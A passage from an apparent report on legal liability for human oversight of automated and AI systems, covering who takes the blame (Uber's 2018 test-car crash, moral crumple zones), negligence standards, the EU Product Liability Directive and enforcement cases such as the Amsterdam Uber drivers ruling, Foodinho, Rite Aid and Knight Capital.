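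Firms can also avoid the trap by agreeing on a fee that the client owes only if the provider's reviewers pass an agreed test, because the English rule applies only to payments for breach. Bauer concedes that the harm from the trap can't exceed the cost of drafting such alternatives. The model doesn't apply where a deterministic check settles whether the work is correct, as a proof checker can for some software. It is more relevant to judgements such as whether a ranking is fair. Customers can use the model's basic idea without waiting for the courts, since a supplier willing to stake part of its fee on a planted-error test offers better evidence of oversight than one that sends a policy document.

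### Who takes the blame

Contracts and fines mostly affect companies, but an approval record contains a person's name, which can expose that person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and that this protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

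In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian while the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023 and received three years' probation. US safety investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Elish's term fits only in part. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, but Uber had designed a job in which inattention was likely.

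An engineer who approves a faulty change faces less legal risk. The AI Act's fines fall on providers and deployers, which in practice means her employer. In most legal systems, the employer is also liable to outsiders for mistakes employees make at work, and German labour courts don't let it recover its loss from an employee who was only slightly careless. Engineers can still go to prison for deliberate wrongdoing. In 2017, a US court sentenced the Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months for his part in the company's emissions fraud, which used software to cheat official tests.

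Regulators who pursue individuals over failed software tend to target senior managers. After the British bank TSB locked customers out of their accounts during a 2018 computer migration, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620. DORA similarly makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk.

Engineers therefore risk unfair blame mostly inside the company, where a manager can dismiss whoever clicked "approve" or pass them over for promotion. Good records can protect the engineer. For example, if they show that she had four minutes for the review, no access to the customer's complaint and a release date the next morning, they are evidence against whoever arranged the review.

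Htin analyses negligence using the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is its size. Htin argues that B approaches infinity when a doctor has to verify a pattern that only the AI can detect. That seems right for some medical scans but not for the fix for employment gaps, which an engineer could have tested on one more CV. If that test costs €5 and prevents a one-in-50 chance of a €5,000 loss, B is €5 and P × L is €100, so skipping the test looks negligent.

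Htin proposes that courts find a deployer negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around human limits. This would move some blame from the overseer to whoever designed her job. Htin would also have courts presume that a developer was negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard. That presumption might reward paperwork, because a firm can follow every step of a risk management standard and still have reviewers who don't read what they review.

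The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts must presume causation when AI is too complex for the victim to explain, but only if the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, a condition Htin omits. Courts can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which gives firms a reason to keep their logs in order. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a job opportunity, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

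### Enforcement so far

No authority has fined anyone for breaching Article 14 or 26, because neither applies yet. In Colorado, a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, according to Staney. The Attorney General has also said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise does not bind the Attorney General and leaves the term undefined. The complaint is fair, although the Chamber represents businesses that want more time.

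The clearest rejection of token human review comes from a case under the GDPR. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision. The appeal depended largely on evidence about the reviewers, as a dispute under Colorado's rule would.

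Other authorities have acted on related failures. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, even though people had acted on the system's alerts. Employees had followed or confronted customers after false matches, and the Commission alleged that Rite Aid had not trained them properly or tested the system's accuracy.

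There is also a case from code review, although it predates coding agents. On 27 July 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required it. On 1 August, old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million, less than 3% of its loss, for inadequate risk controls. It did not fine the technician.
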